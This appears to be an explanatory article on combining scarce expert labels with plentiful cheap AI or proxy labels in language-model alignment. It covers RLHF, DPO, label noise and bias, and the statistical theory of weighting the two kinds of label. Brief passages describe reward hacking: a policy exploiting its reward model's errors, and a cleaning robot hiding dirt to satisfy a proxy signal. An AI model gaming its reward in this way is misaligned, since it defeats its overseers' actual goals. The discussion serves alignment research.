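# Learning from cheap and expensive labels when aligning language models

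## What are cheap and expensive labels, and why does aligning a language model need both?

A large language model is a program that produces text. It gets its general abilities by learning to predict the next word across a large body of writing, but that training alone does not make it answer questions well or withhold dangerous advice. Developers therefore train it further on judgements of its behaviour, which is most of what people mean by aligning a model. Each judgement, called a label, is a record of whether a person or another program thought the model's output was good. Labels vary widely in price and reliability, so a developer with a fixed budget has to decide how many of each kind to buy.

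*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 health consultations to Japanese practice. Each consultation comes with about 13 criteria, such as whether the answer tells a user with chest pain to call an ambulance. Physicians were paid about 11,000 yen per case (about $70 at 150 yen to the dollar) for a planned hour of work. Half of that hour was for preparing the criteria. The other half was split between two reviewers, who each had 15 minutes to check the wording and decide which criteria one AI-written answer met. If pay followed the planned minutes, one physician's verdict on one criterion cost about $1.40. This overstates the price of judging alone, because the reviewers were also editing the criteria in that time.

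The team also tried AI judges, meaning language models that read the conversation and one criterion and return "met" or "not met". A verdict from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on a low reasoning setting cost $0.00084, and one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cost $0.00586. So the physician cost somewhere between 240 and 1,700 times as much. The gap decides what anyone can attempt: to compare 18 models on two versions of the test, the study needed 110,808 verdicts. At the physicians' rate that is roughly $156,000, and at Gemini's rate it is $93. (In the end the team mostly used an open model on its own hardware.)

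*ProMedical* (2026) reports paying licensed physicians with at least five years of practice $4 for each judged instance, while an oncologist's labelling can run to $500 an hour according to *Metric Match* (2026). For everyday preference data, *Lecture 7* of Lambert's course on training language models estimates $1 to $10 or more for a human judgement and under one cent for an AI one. Some tasks have no going rate. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) gives the example of judging whether software written by an AI hides a security flaw. Reliable labels of subtly insecure code would be extremely expensive, and more so if the code looks unlike anything in which people have found flaws before.

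An expensive label is a judgement that the developer treats as ground truth for the task, such as an expert's verdict or a measured outcome. A cheap label is an approximate judgement of the same thing from a proxy labeller, which can be an AI judge, a simple rule or a less skilled person. There are n expensive labels and N cheap ones, and N is usually far larger than n.

### From a label to a change in the model

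Most labels for training chatbots are comparisons. A labeller sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one, which gives a preference pair. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) explains that people struggle to give accurate absolute ratings and find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer. Labellers often also mark how strongly they prefer it, on a scale of five or eight points, but training typically keeps only which answer they chose. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer may not be correct, since the labeller only has to prefer it to the other one, and sometimes both are wrong.

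To turn comparisons into something a computer can maximise, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every answer a to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, a), and that the chance of a labeller preferring a to b depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

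When two answers have the same score, the labeller is equally likely to pick either. An answer that scores 1 point higher has a 73% chance of being picked, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance. Adding the same amount to every score for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can't show how good an answer is in absolute terms.

The next step is to estimate the scores. Dong and colleagues take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it on preference pairs. The result is a reward model. For each pair with a preferred answer $a_w$ and a rejected answer $a_l$, training reduces the loss

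$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,a_w) - r(x,a_l)\big)$$

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred answer 1 point above the other answer, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below. In the second case, training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's.

Then comes reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model in training goes by the name of policy, written π, because mathematically it is a rule that assigns probabilities to answers. Training maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀:

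$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,a)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big)$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets how strongly the training objective penalises that distance. The optimal policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by 1. The trained policy then favours the better one by 2.7 to 1 if β = 1, and by about 22,000 to 1 if β = 0.1. A low β therefore makes the policy rely heavily on the reward model, whose mistakes it can learn to exploit.

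The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When an AI model supplies the comparisons, it is called RLAIF, and the other steps stay the same. Lambert writes that RLAIF has become the default after an early debate over whether it worked, although the leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), gets rid of the reward model. The derivation, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out step by step, starts from the formula for the best policy and solves it for the score. That gives r(x, a) = β log(π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between scores, so the awkward extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss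 on the policy itself:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(a_w|x)}{\pi_0(a_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(a_l|x)}{\pi_0(a_l|x)}\right)$$

Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the starting model and lowers that of the rejected one. Dong and colleagues note that, if the optimisation is perfect, this produces the same policy as the two-stage method. It is also much easier to run, because the usual reinforcement learning algorithm keeps four models in memory at once.

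A drawback of standard DPO is that it learns from a fixed set of comparisons collected before training, while the model keeps changing. Dong and colleagues cite a measurement from Anthropic's early RLHF work in which the ratio between the new and the old probability of an answer averaged more than exp(25), or about 70 billion. Labels on the old model's answers are little help in judging answers it would almost never have written. The remedy is to collect new comparisons on the current model's answers each round, which quickly gets expensive with human labelers. Lambert puts a small contract with a data vendor at about $500,000 for some six weeks of deliveries, and expects the buyer to throw out a good part of the early batches. Dong and colleagues could not afford human labels at each round, so they trained a preference model on public datasets and used it to label the new answers. Any reward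 model does much the same job, since it is trained on a limited number of comparisons and can then score any number of answers.

### How many labels, and which mistakes they contain

Sample complexity is the number of labelled examples needed to reach a given error with a given confidence. Suppose a developer wants to estimate the share of a model's medical answers that contain a dangerous mistake, to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. About 385 expert labels on randomly chosen answers are enough. Getting within 1 point takes about 9,600, because the number of labels grows with the square of the precision. At ProMedical's $4 a label, the cost rises from about $1,500 to about $38,000.

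Training a model has a sample complexity too, but no formula this simple gives it, and it depends heavily on what the model already knows. Mallen and Belrose fine-tuned three models to judge answers to exam questions. Even 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out what Llama-3 8B, a small open model, knew, while 256 brought out most of what the larger Llama-3 70B knew. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten labels, although some of that may be due to earlier training or to OpenAI's own fine-tuning service.

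Calculations like these assume that the labels are correct. When some are wrong, the effect depends on whether the errors are random or systematic. Random errors are independent of the input and average out. If each labeller picks the worse of two answers 20% of the time, purely by chance, the majority verdict of five labellers is right 94% of the time, and that of fifteen is right 99.6% of the time. Systematic errors follow a pattern, so they don't average out. If an AI judge always picks the longer answer, it will be wrong whenever the shorter one is better, however many labels it produces. Buying more cheap labels therefore reduces random error but not systematic error.

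Hisada and colleagues measured both random and systematic error in AI judges. They ran their main judge three times over the same 997 items, and the runs agreed on 92 to 94% of them; the remaining disagreement is mostly noise. All nine judge configurations they tested also gave lower scores than the physicians' settled verdicts, by 0.05 to 0.22 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and repeating the grading would not reduce this strictness. Whether the strictness does harm depends on how the scores are used. A judge that is equally strict with both answers to a prompt still ranks them correctly, and the Bradley-Terry formula cancels the strictness out, though it does not cancel a bias toward long answers, which favours one answer over the other.

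Lambert reports a rule of thumb from early arguments over RLHF and RLAIF that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. The Japanese figures fit it loosely. Two physicians agreed on only 75.6% of the items they both graded, well below the AI judge's agreement with itself, though a fair comparison would have the same physician grade twice. Human labels also have some bias, because labellers reward flattery and length and give too much weight to an answer's opening words.

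Disagreement between doctors also shows that "ground truth" here means only the best judgement available. In the Japanese study, two physicians graded each answer separately, and a group centred on the physician co-authors then settled the differences. The best AI judge scored 0.851 against the settled labels, on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, while the two physicians scored only 0.756 against each other. This doesn't show that the judge outdid the doctors, because their own agreement with the settled labels was slightly higher than the judge's, at 0.858 and 0.898. The physicians' scores are somewhat inflated, since their verdicts went into the settling. This second round of checking is part of what makes these labels expensive, and errors can remain even after it.

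An AI judge that agrees well with physicians on one test also may not agree with them on the next. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews a study of real cases in which the ratings of more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of matched AI evaluators. In another study it reviews, the best of five AI judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. The review recommends checking an AI judge against physicians separately for every criterion, which requires expensive labels even in a project that plans to use almost entirely cheap ones.

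### The problem in AI safety

AI safety researchers described this problem before language models were of much use. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sorts accidents by where the design goes wrong. In one class, the designer can evaluate the true objective, for example by asking a person, but this is too expensive to do often, and the system extrapolates badly from the few evaluations it gets. The paper calls the task of preventing such accidents "scalable oversight".

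"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses the example of a robot that cleans offices. The real objective is something like how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for several hours. Nobody can do that for every training run, so the designer relies on signals that are easier to get, such as whether the user looks pleased or whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot trained on visible dirt alone may sweep the mess under a rug. The paper suggests combining a few evaluations of the true objective with frequent evaluations of an imperfect proxy.

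The paper makes the idea precise as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, drawing heavily on an informal essay by co-author Paul Christiano. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes, but its performance counts on all of them. It could ignore the unlabelled episodes and learn slowly from the rest, but the aim is to learn much faster, ideally almost as fast as if every episode had a label. As a first test, the paper proposes a simple control task that reveals the reward on a random 10% of episodes. In a harder and more interesting version, the agent chooses which episodes to ask about. In both versions, much of the work is finding proxies that predict the reward and learning when they stop predicting it. Christiano and his co-authors also hoped that relying on cheap feedback to predict a rare, reliable verdict would give the agent a reason to keep the two consistent,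 and so not to hide dirt under the rug.

A year later, Christiano and several co-authors had a working system, which they described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They observed that using human feedback directly as the reward would be prohibitively expensive, so they had people compare short clips of behaviour instead. They report solving Atari games and simulated robot movement tasks with feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. RLHF for language models descends from that work.

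The meaning of "scalable oversight" has since changed, and much of the research under that name now aims to improve each judgement, for example by giving human judges AI assistants. Mallen and Belrose returned to the 2016 meaning, which concerns the quantitative question of how to reduce the cost of high-quality supervision. They also changed what the labels are for. The 2016 agent had to learn its task from scratch, whereas a pretrained language model may already have learned to distinguish safe code from unsafe code, in which case the labels only have to train it to report that distinction.

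## What happens when many flawed labels are mixed with a few correct ones?

If a proxy labeller makes only random mistakes, a developer can make up for them by collecting more labels. Suppose each label marks an answer as acceptable (+1) or unacceptable (−1), and the developer wants to know the average μ of the correct labels. If the labeller flips a fraction q of them at random, the average becomes (1 − 2q)μ. Dividing by 1 − 2q recovers μ but also magnifies the sampling noise, raising the variance (the expected squared error) by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2q)². Each of these labels therefore carries about (1 − 2q)² as much information as a correct one.

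| Accuracy of the labels | Information per label | Labels needed to replace 100 correct ones |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.64 | 156 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 278 |
| 70% | 0.16 | 625 |
| 60% | 0.04 | 2,500 |
| 55% | 0.01 | 10,000 |

These figures are exact when half the answers are acceptable. Noise does more harm when most of the correct labels are the same. If 95% of answers are acceptable, replacing one correct label takes about ten labels of 80% accuracy rather than 2.8.

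The same factor appears in learning theory. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) gives a standard bound on the number of labels needed to learn a classifier with error ε. The bound grows as d/(ε(1 − 2q)²), where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of possible classifiers is. Asking several workers to label each item and taking the majority label leads to the same factor and a slightly higher total number of labels, so on these bounds a developer gains nothing by paying for repeat labels instead of labelling new items.

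In the Japanese health study, a physician's verdict cost up to 1,700 times as much as an AI judge's. At that price ratio, if the judge's errors were purely random, it would be better value than the physician as long as it was right more than 51.2% of the time, which is barely better than chance. The main limit on cheap labels is therefore their systematic error.

Random flips do have one lasting effect on a reward model. With a fifth of the labels flipped, an answer that is 3 points better wins 77% of its comparisons instead of 95%, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns that into a gap of only 1.2 points. The order of the answers survives but the scores get squeezed together, and collecting more labels doesn't help, because the ordinary loss assumes that nobody flipped anything. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a corrected DPO loss for a known flip rate:

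$$\frac{(1-q)\,L(a_w,a_l) - q\,L(a_l,a_w)}{1-2q}$$

L is the usual loss with the first answer treated as preferred. Averaged over the random flips, this expression equals the loss on the correct labels, so the correction removes the distortion, but it can't restore the lost information. According to the guide, most real annotation noise is between 5 and 20%.

In experiments on language models, flipping some of the labels while keeping their total number fixed made the models worse. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared models trained by DPO on partly flipped labels with a model trained the same way on the original labels. The models trained on flipped labels had a win rate of 45.9% when 10% of the labels were flipped and 34.5% when 30% were, where 50% would mean that the flips did no harm. *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped up to 30% of the labels in a set of safety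 comparisons, and every method it tested performed worse, including the one with the corrected loss function.

Real labelling mistakes usually depend on the input. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) simulated flipped labels whose probability varied with features such as length, and ordinary DPO was again among the methods whose performance fell most. More labels can make up for such mistakes only on the kinds of item the labeller gets right more than half the time. A judge with a strong bias towards longer answers does not meet this condition when the shorter answer is better.

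### Pooling against weighting

The simplest way to use both kinds of label is to combine them and train on the full set. *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data* (Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu, 2024) explains what goes wrong, using a problem small enough to solve by hand. "Surrogate data" is the paper's term for data from a cheaper source that differs from the source of interest.

The task is to estimate d unknown numbers, such as the values that experts place on each of 100 qualities of an answer. Each expensive label is a noisy reading of all 100 numbers, with a variance of 1 on each. The cheap labels are equally noisy readings of the proxy labeller's values, which differ slightly from the experts' values. B is the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of values. In the example below, B is 0.5, so the two sets typically differ by 0.07 on each quality.

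Averaging the n expensive labels alone gives an expected squared error of d/n. If the developer pools everything, a share N/(n+N) of the average comes from the cheap labels and brings that share of the bias with it:

$$\text{pooled error} = \left(\frac{N}{n+N}\right)^2 B + \frac{d}{n+N}$$

As N grows, the second term approaches zero and the first approaches B. The expensive labels then make no difference because the cheap ones far outnumber them.

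The alternative is to average each kind separately and then combine the averages, with weight α on the cheap one:

$$\text{weighted error} = \alpha^2\left(B + \frac{d}{N}\right) + (1-\alpha)^2\,\frac{d}{n}$$

This is smallest when α = (d/n)/(B + d/N + d/n). With d = 100, B = 0.5 and N = 10,000, the errors are:

| Expensive labels | Expensive only | Pooled | Weighted | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
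| 100 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.084 | 0.16 |

With 100 expensive labels, pooling them with the cheap ones halves the error. With 1,000, pooling makes the error four times as large, so the developer would do better to discard the cheap labels. Pooling stops helping at about 204 expensive labels. The best weighting counts each expensive label 1 + NB/d times as heavily as a cheap one. This ratio doesn't depend on n, and here it is 51.

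Substituting the best α into the formula gives an error whose reciprocal is the sum of two reciprocals, one for each kind of label. Since n' expensive labels alone would give an error of d/n', the effective sample size of the mixture is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n + \frac{d}{B + d/N}$$

The cheap labels therefore add the equivalent of a fixed number of expensive ones, whatever n is. In the example, 200 cheap labels are equivalent to 100 expensive ones, 1,000 to 167, and 10,000 to 196, and the equivalent can never exceed d/B = 200. Adding the equivalent of 196 expensive labels nearly triples the effective sample size of someone who has 100, but increases it by only 2% for someone who has 10,000. Halving the bias of each value cuts B to a quarter and raises the limit from 200 to 800, so after the first thousand or so cheap labels, improving the judge helps far more than collecting more labels from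 it.

### Finding the right weight

According to the formula, cheap data always helps a little, even if B is enormous and the proxy labeller's values have nothing to do with the experts'. Jain and colleagues trace this oddity to Stein's paradox, a mid-twentieth-century result in statistics. When someone estimates three or more averages at once, pulling all the estimates toward an arbitrary point by a carefully chosen amount lowers the total expected squared error. This works because noise tends to push the estimates away from any fixed point, and a slight pull back toward it corrects for the noise on average.

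The best weight α for the cheap average depends on B, which isn't known in advance but can be estimated from the data. The squared distance between the expensive average and the cheap average has an expected value of B + d/N + d/n, which is exactly the denominator of the best α. When there are many numbers to estimate, the observed squared distance is close to this expected value. The weight doesn't have to be precise, since anything between zero and twice the best α beats using the expensive labels alone. With 1,000 expensive labels, any weight between zero and 0.33 is an improvement, but pooling gives the cheap labels a weight of 0.91, which is far outside that range.

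For real models, Jain and colleagues hold out some of the expensive labels, train with a range of weights and keep the weight that does best on the held-out set. They prove that this comes close to the best possible weight for one kind of linear regression, given enough data. This method can use a lot of labels. Their film-review experiments used 10,000 reviews for validation, and few developers can set aside that many expert labels. With 100 held-out labels, a measured accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 4 percentage points, enough to hide most differences between weights.

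They also offer a scaling law, meaning an empirical formula for how error falls as data grows, which predicts the result of a mixture from models trained on each source separately. Write E(n) for the excess error after training on n expensive labels alone, C(N) for the same with N cheap ones, and C(∞) for the level at which the cheap data stops helping. Then

$$\text{excess error} \approx \alpha^2 C(\infty) + \Big[\alpha^2\big(C(N)-C(\infty)\big)^{1/\beta} + (1-\alpha)^2 E(n)^{1/\beta}\Big]^{\beta}$$

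The error E(n) shrinks in proportion to 1/n^β, so a larger exponent β means the error falls faster. When β = 1, the law matches the formula for the weighted average. A developer would train a few models on small samples of each source, fit the two curves, and use them to find the best weight and how many cheap labels are worth having.

To test this on text, Jain and colleagues classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. The cheap data were either film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes or book reviews from Goodreads. In the experiments they describe, the best weighted mixture beat training on either source alone, and its error kept falling as either source grew. The error of the unweighted mixture sometimes rose as they added cheap data. According to their fitted curves, the error of a simple linear classifier would level off at about 10% with unlimited IMDB reviews, 25% with Rotten Tomatoes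 reviews and 20% with book reviews. Film reviews from another site were a worse substitute than book reviews, so similarity of subject is a poor guide to B.

Those fits also weaken the idea of a fixed bonus, because β was 0.27 for the linear classifier, well below 1. Suppose the IMDB reviews alone leave an excess error of 5 points and the developer adds unlimited Rotten Tomatoes reviews at the best weight. The scaling law then implies a gain equivalent to about 10% more IMDB reviews. Halving the excess error to 2.5 points takes 13 times as many IMDB reviews, and the gain is then about 5%. The bonus is now worth more reviews than before, but it is a smaller share of the total. As in the simple example, cheap data matters less and less as expensive data accumulates.

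In an image experiment closer to AI labelling, Jain and colleagues had a small network label 50,000 images from an unrelated collection, then used these as the cheap data for a standard ten-class task. The law predicted the errors well. But the labelling network had learned from 10,000 correctly labelled images from the real task, so its labels carried information that a developer with fewer expensive labels would not have.

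The text models were small classifiers, so the law may not carry over to training a chatbot. The larger one was a network with 32 hidden units that took each review as a list of 884 numbers. Jain and colleagues call the law an approximation and expect it to fail if the two sources have very different exponents. *Data Value in the Age of Scaling* (2025), which studies language models trained on real and synthetic text, argues that laws of this type rest on strong modelling assumptions and often overlook the long tail of rare knowledge.

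### What the general bounds add

An older result seems to contradict the claim that a little cheap data always helps. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bounded the error of a classifier trained on a weighted mixture of two sources. They assumed very little about the data, so the bound holds for any pair of sources. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the excess error is at most proportional to

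$$\sqrt{d\left(\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{n} + \frac{\alpha^2}{N}\right)} + \alpha A$$

Here d is again the VC dimension, and A measures how much the sources differ. Its two main parts are a distance between the two sets of inputs and the lowest combined error that a single classifier can achieve on both sources.

Once the number of expensive labels, n, exceeds d/A², the bound is smallest at α = 0, so the developer should ignore the cheap data even if it is unlimited. In an example based on the paper's experiments, with d = 1,601 and A = 0.715, this threshold is about 3,130 expensive labels.

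The disagreement with Jain and colleagues comes from how the two analyses combine noise and bias. Giving unlimited cheap data a small weight α lowers the noise term of the bound by α√(d/n) and raises the bias term by αA, so it helps only if √(d/n) is larger than A. In the expected squared error, the bias term is α²B, which is negligible when α is small, so some small weight always helps. Jain and colleagues remark that the older kind of bound misses part of the benefit of weighting. The difference matters little in practice. If A² and B are the same size, d/A² is both the threshold for n and the most that cheap data can add to the effective sample size, so above that threshold the cheap data would less than double the effective sample.

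Ben-David and colleagues tested the idea on Amazon reviews, with clothing reviews as the target and reviews of books, DVDs and other goods as the plentiful source. The bound was useless for predicting the error, since for books and DVDs the distance term alone was well over one half, the error rate of random guessing. But the bound had the same shape as the measured error, and the α that minimised the bound also gave low error in the tests. The best weight on the other products' reviews fell as the number of clothing reviews grew.

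Training a classifier to tell the two sets of reviews apart gave an estimate of A, the distance between their inputs, without using any labels. The second part, the error of the best shared classifier, was left out because it was negligible for product reviews. An AI judge, by contrast, can label the same prompts and answers that the experts would see, so the distance between inputs is zero and only the second part remains. That part is at least as large as the share of items on which the judge and the experts consistently disagree, and measuring it requires expensive labels.

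Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, studied how low the error can go with the best possible method. They mostly assume that the same classifier is best for both the cheap source and the real task, so unlimited cheap data would eventually lead to it. How slowly this happens depends on their transfer exponent ρ. Up to a constant, a classifier with excess error e on the cheap source can have an excess error as high as e^(1/ρ) on the real task. If ρ = 1, this limit falls in proportion to the error on the cheap source. If ρ = 2, guaranteeing an excess error of 1% on the real task takes an excess error of 0.01% on the cheap source, ignoring the constant. A cheap dataset made up mostly of obvious cases has a high ρ, because it contains few examples near the line between good and bad.

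When the labels are nearly free of random noise, the best achievable excess error with n expensive labels and N cheap ones is roughly the smaller of d/n and (d/N)^(1/ρ). With d = 100, 10,000 cheap labels are worth about 10,000 expensive ones if ρ = 1, about 1,000 if ρ = 2, and about 320 if ρ = 4. The value of the cheap labels grows without limit as more are added, and a million of them with ρ = 2 are worth about 10,000 expensive ones. Hanneke and Kpotufe show that if the best classifiers for the two sources differ, the difference adds an unavoidable amount to the error, which limits how many expensive labels the cheap ones can replace.

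It follows that, up to a constant factor, no method beats using only the better of the two datasets. Mixing can still reduce the error within that factor. In the weighted average, for example, the best mixture never has less than half the error of the better source. Theorists can ignore a factor of two, but it may double a developer's bill for expert labels.

It is harder to know which dataset is better. Comparing two classifiers on n held-out labels estimates the difference between their error rates only to within about 1/√n, or 0.1 for 100 labels, and the cheap data may have brought the error far below that. Hanneke and Kpotufe consider only classifiers that do nearly as well as possible on the cheap labels, then use the expensive labels to choose among them. This achieves the best rate even when ρ is unknown, though they describe their procedures as theoretical.

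### Tests on language models

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, pooled correct and incorrect labels in DPO training. They took human preference pairs, flipped 40% of the labels at random, and restored the correct labels on a fifth of the pairs. In a task of summarising forum posts, a small model trained on the pooled labels beat reference summaries 65% of the time. The same figure was 80% for a model trained entirely on correct labels and 48% before either kind of training. In a dialogue task, the figures were 55%, 68% and 44%. A correction that directly estimates the labeller's error recovered most of the difference between pooled and correct labels.

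Although the paper is about bias, these flips are random errors, so the (1 − 2q)² rule applies. In every 100 pairs, the 80 noisy labels are worth about 3 correct ones, which brings the total to 23 with the best weighting. Weighting all 100 labels equally lowers the total to 13, because the noisy majority dilutes the signal. By this estimate, training on the correct fifth alone would have beaten pooling, but Xia and colleagues did not include that comparison. In a second dialogue experiment, they replaced the flips with the verdicts of a weak AI judge, which agreed with a stronger one on 62% of pairs. Pooling again fell short. It reached 72%, compared with 84% when the stronger judge supplied every label.

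Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of weighting in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*. They trained reward models on 45,000 comparisons by users of Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers, and 110,000 by Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which agreed with the users' votes 68% of the time. They then tested how well the models predicted preferences on expert-level prompts. When all examples were weighted equally, models trained on the human labels alone did best. Adding the AI labels made predictions slightly worse or at best no better, and models trained on the AI labels alone did badly.

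Random error alone could explain this. If the human votes were correct and Gemini's errors purely random, the pooled set would be about as informative as 46,000 human labels, hardly more than the 45,000 it started with. Giving Gemini's labels the best single weight would raise that to about 59,000. These numbers are rough because the human votes are also noisy.

Driss and colleagues learned a weight for every example instead of using a single weight for each source. Their method trains the reward model, measures its loss on 3,000 expert-level comparisons, and calculates how that loss would change if each training example counted slightly more or less. It then adjusts the weights and trains again. With learned weights, the mixture gave better results than the human labels alone, even when those also had learned weights. The gain depends on having the 3,000 extra comparisons, and in some runs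 the weights began to overfit them. A smaller set may be enough. In an experiment on science and coding questions, reserving 250 comparisons to set the weights and training on the rest gave better results than training on all of them.

Selecting examples can also introduce a bias. Driss and colleagues tried an existing method that scores each example by its estimated usefulness and keeps the highest-scoring ones. When they kept only the top 10% of a large set of human votes, the share of pairs in which voters preferred the shorter answer rose from 40% to 81%. The resulting reward model had a loss of 1.74 on the science and coding test, far worse than the 0.69 it would get by rating every answer the same. Keeping the top 90% gave a loss of 0.64.

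Weighting examples individually can remove the limit on how much biased labels help, which a single α can't do. Driss and colleagues prove this for a linear model in which half the cheap labels are exactly right and the rest are off by a small, systematic amount. Training on all the data and then fine-tuning on a few correct labels leaves an error that more cheap data can't remove. Training on the subset of cheap examples that gives the lowest error on those same correct labels brings the error to zero as the cheap data grows, and four correct labels are enough. The proof assumes a search through every possible subset, which is impractical, and it needs a large group of unbiased cheap labels. A judge that favors longer answers in every comparison provides such a group only among pairs of about the same length.

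## When can proxy feedback provably reduce the number of expert labels needed?

Giving cheap labels a low weight limits how much of their bias reaches the model, but does not correct it. The bias can be corrected if the proxy labeller's mistakes follow a pattern that a few expert labels can reveal. *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (Zhu, de Souza and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions under which this works and derives how many expert labels are then enough.

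Their running example has an experienced doctor, whose advice is scarce, and a student doctor, whose advice is plentiful. Two patients in their twenties complain of morning headaches. The student doctor blames stress and prescribes painkillers. The experienced doctor knows that a headache after lying down can be a sign of a brain tumour, and orders a blood test. For a third patient, a 40-year-old teacher with fever, nausea and back pain, the student doctor gives advice about rest and exercise, while the experienced doctor orders a heart recording (an ECG).

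### Why proxy data alone is not enough

Suppose the student doctor scores painkillers 1 point above a blood test for the morning headache, while the experienced doctor scores the blood test 3 points above painkillers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the student picks painkillers in 73% of comparisons. Collecting a million of the student's comparisons would measure that 73% very precisely but provide no information about the experienced doctor's preferences. If the starting model is equally likely to suggest either treatment and β = 1, a policy trained on the student's labels favours painkillers by 2.7 to 1, while one trained on the experienced doctor's labels favours the blood test by 20 to 1.

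The problem is general, because the chance of each proxy label depends only on the proxy's own scores. Imagine two hospitals with the same student doctor but with experts who disagree with each other. The student's labels look the same in both places, so any method that uses only those labels produces the same policy in both, and that policy is wrong for at least one of the experts. Zhu and colleagues conclude that even unlimited proxy data and a perfect model of the proxy's scores lead at best to the proxy's policy. (A pretrained language model may know more medicine than the student does, but that knowledge comes from its earlier training and not from the labels.)

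### Four conditions on the proxy

Write π_E for the policy that unlimited expert labels would produce, π_P for the one that unlimited proxy labels would produce, and π(·|x) for a policy's whole distribution of answers to a prompt x. Zhu and colleagues start by requiring that the two doctors sort patients into the same groups:

$$\pi_E(\cdot|x_1)=\pi_E(\cdot|x_2) \iff \pi_P(\cdot|x_1)=\pi_P(\cdot|x_2)$$

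Zhu and colleagues call this condition shared level sets, where a level set is a set of inputs with the same output. It holds if each doctor treats the two headache patients alike, however the patients word their complaints. They think it is reasonable to expect this of a student doctor, whose basic medical training covers picking out the relevant details, but not of crowd workers with no medical background.

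The condition fails if the student blames stress for every headache, whatever the time of day, because the experienced doctor treats morning headaches differently and the student's labels don't reflect that difference. The paper's example therefore meets the condition only if the student gives at least slightly different advice for morning headaches. It does no harm if the student separates two kinds of patient that the expert treats alike, because a correction can merge them again. The proof never uses the half of the condition that rules this out.

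The next condition, image inclusion, concerns the range of advice. Every distribution of answers that the expert gives to some prompt must also be one that the proxy gives to some prompt, possibly the wrong one. With X as the set of all prompts:

$$\pi_E(X) \subseteq \pi_P(X)$$

A student can meet this condition even if they order blood tests and ECGs for the wrong patients. A rater who has never heard of an ECG can't meet it, and neither can a student who is never confident. If the experienced doctor orders a blood test with 95% probability, a student who never puts more than 80% on any one course of action won't match that distribution for any patient.

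The answers must also vary in only a few ways. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10⁴⁷⁰ different texts of 100 tokens. A distribution of answers gives a probability to every one of them. Zhu and colleagues assume that D numbers are enough to identify any distribution that either doctor uses. Formally, a decoder φ turns each point of a region V into a distribution of answers, with

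$$\pi_E(X) \subseteq \pi_P(X) \subseteq \varphi(V), \qquad V \subset \mathbb{R}^D$$

Different points must give different distributions, and points that are close together must give similar ones. This low-dimensional encoding is plausible in a clinic where the advice depends on a few things, such as the urgency of the case and the organ involved. It fails for a model that must repeat any password a user types, because every prompt needs a distribution very different from all the others, and a few numbers can't encode that many if nearby points must give similar distributions.

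Finally, the expert must not draw sharp distinctions between cases that the proxy treats almost alike. For some constant L,

$$d\big(\pi_E(\cdot|x_1),\pi_E(\cdot|x_2)\big) \le L\; d\big(\pi_P(\cdot|x_1),\pi_P(\cdot|x_2)\big)$$

Here d is β times the largest difference between the log-probabilities that two distributions give to the same answer. A map with such a limit is called Lipschitz. The condition holds if the student's doses are a little off but rise and fall with the expert's. Zhu and colleagues would not rely on the condition for anonymous crowd workers or raters who may be adversarial.

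If the number of prompts is finite and the doctors share level sets, some L always exists, but a large L raises the number of expert labels needed. For example, if the student chooses painkillers over a blood test for 70% of morning headaches and 71% of evening ones, while the experienced doctor does so for 5% and 90%, L must be at least 85.

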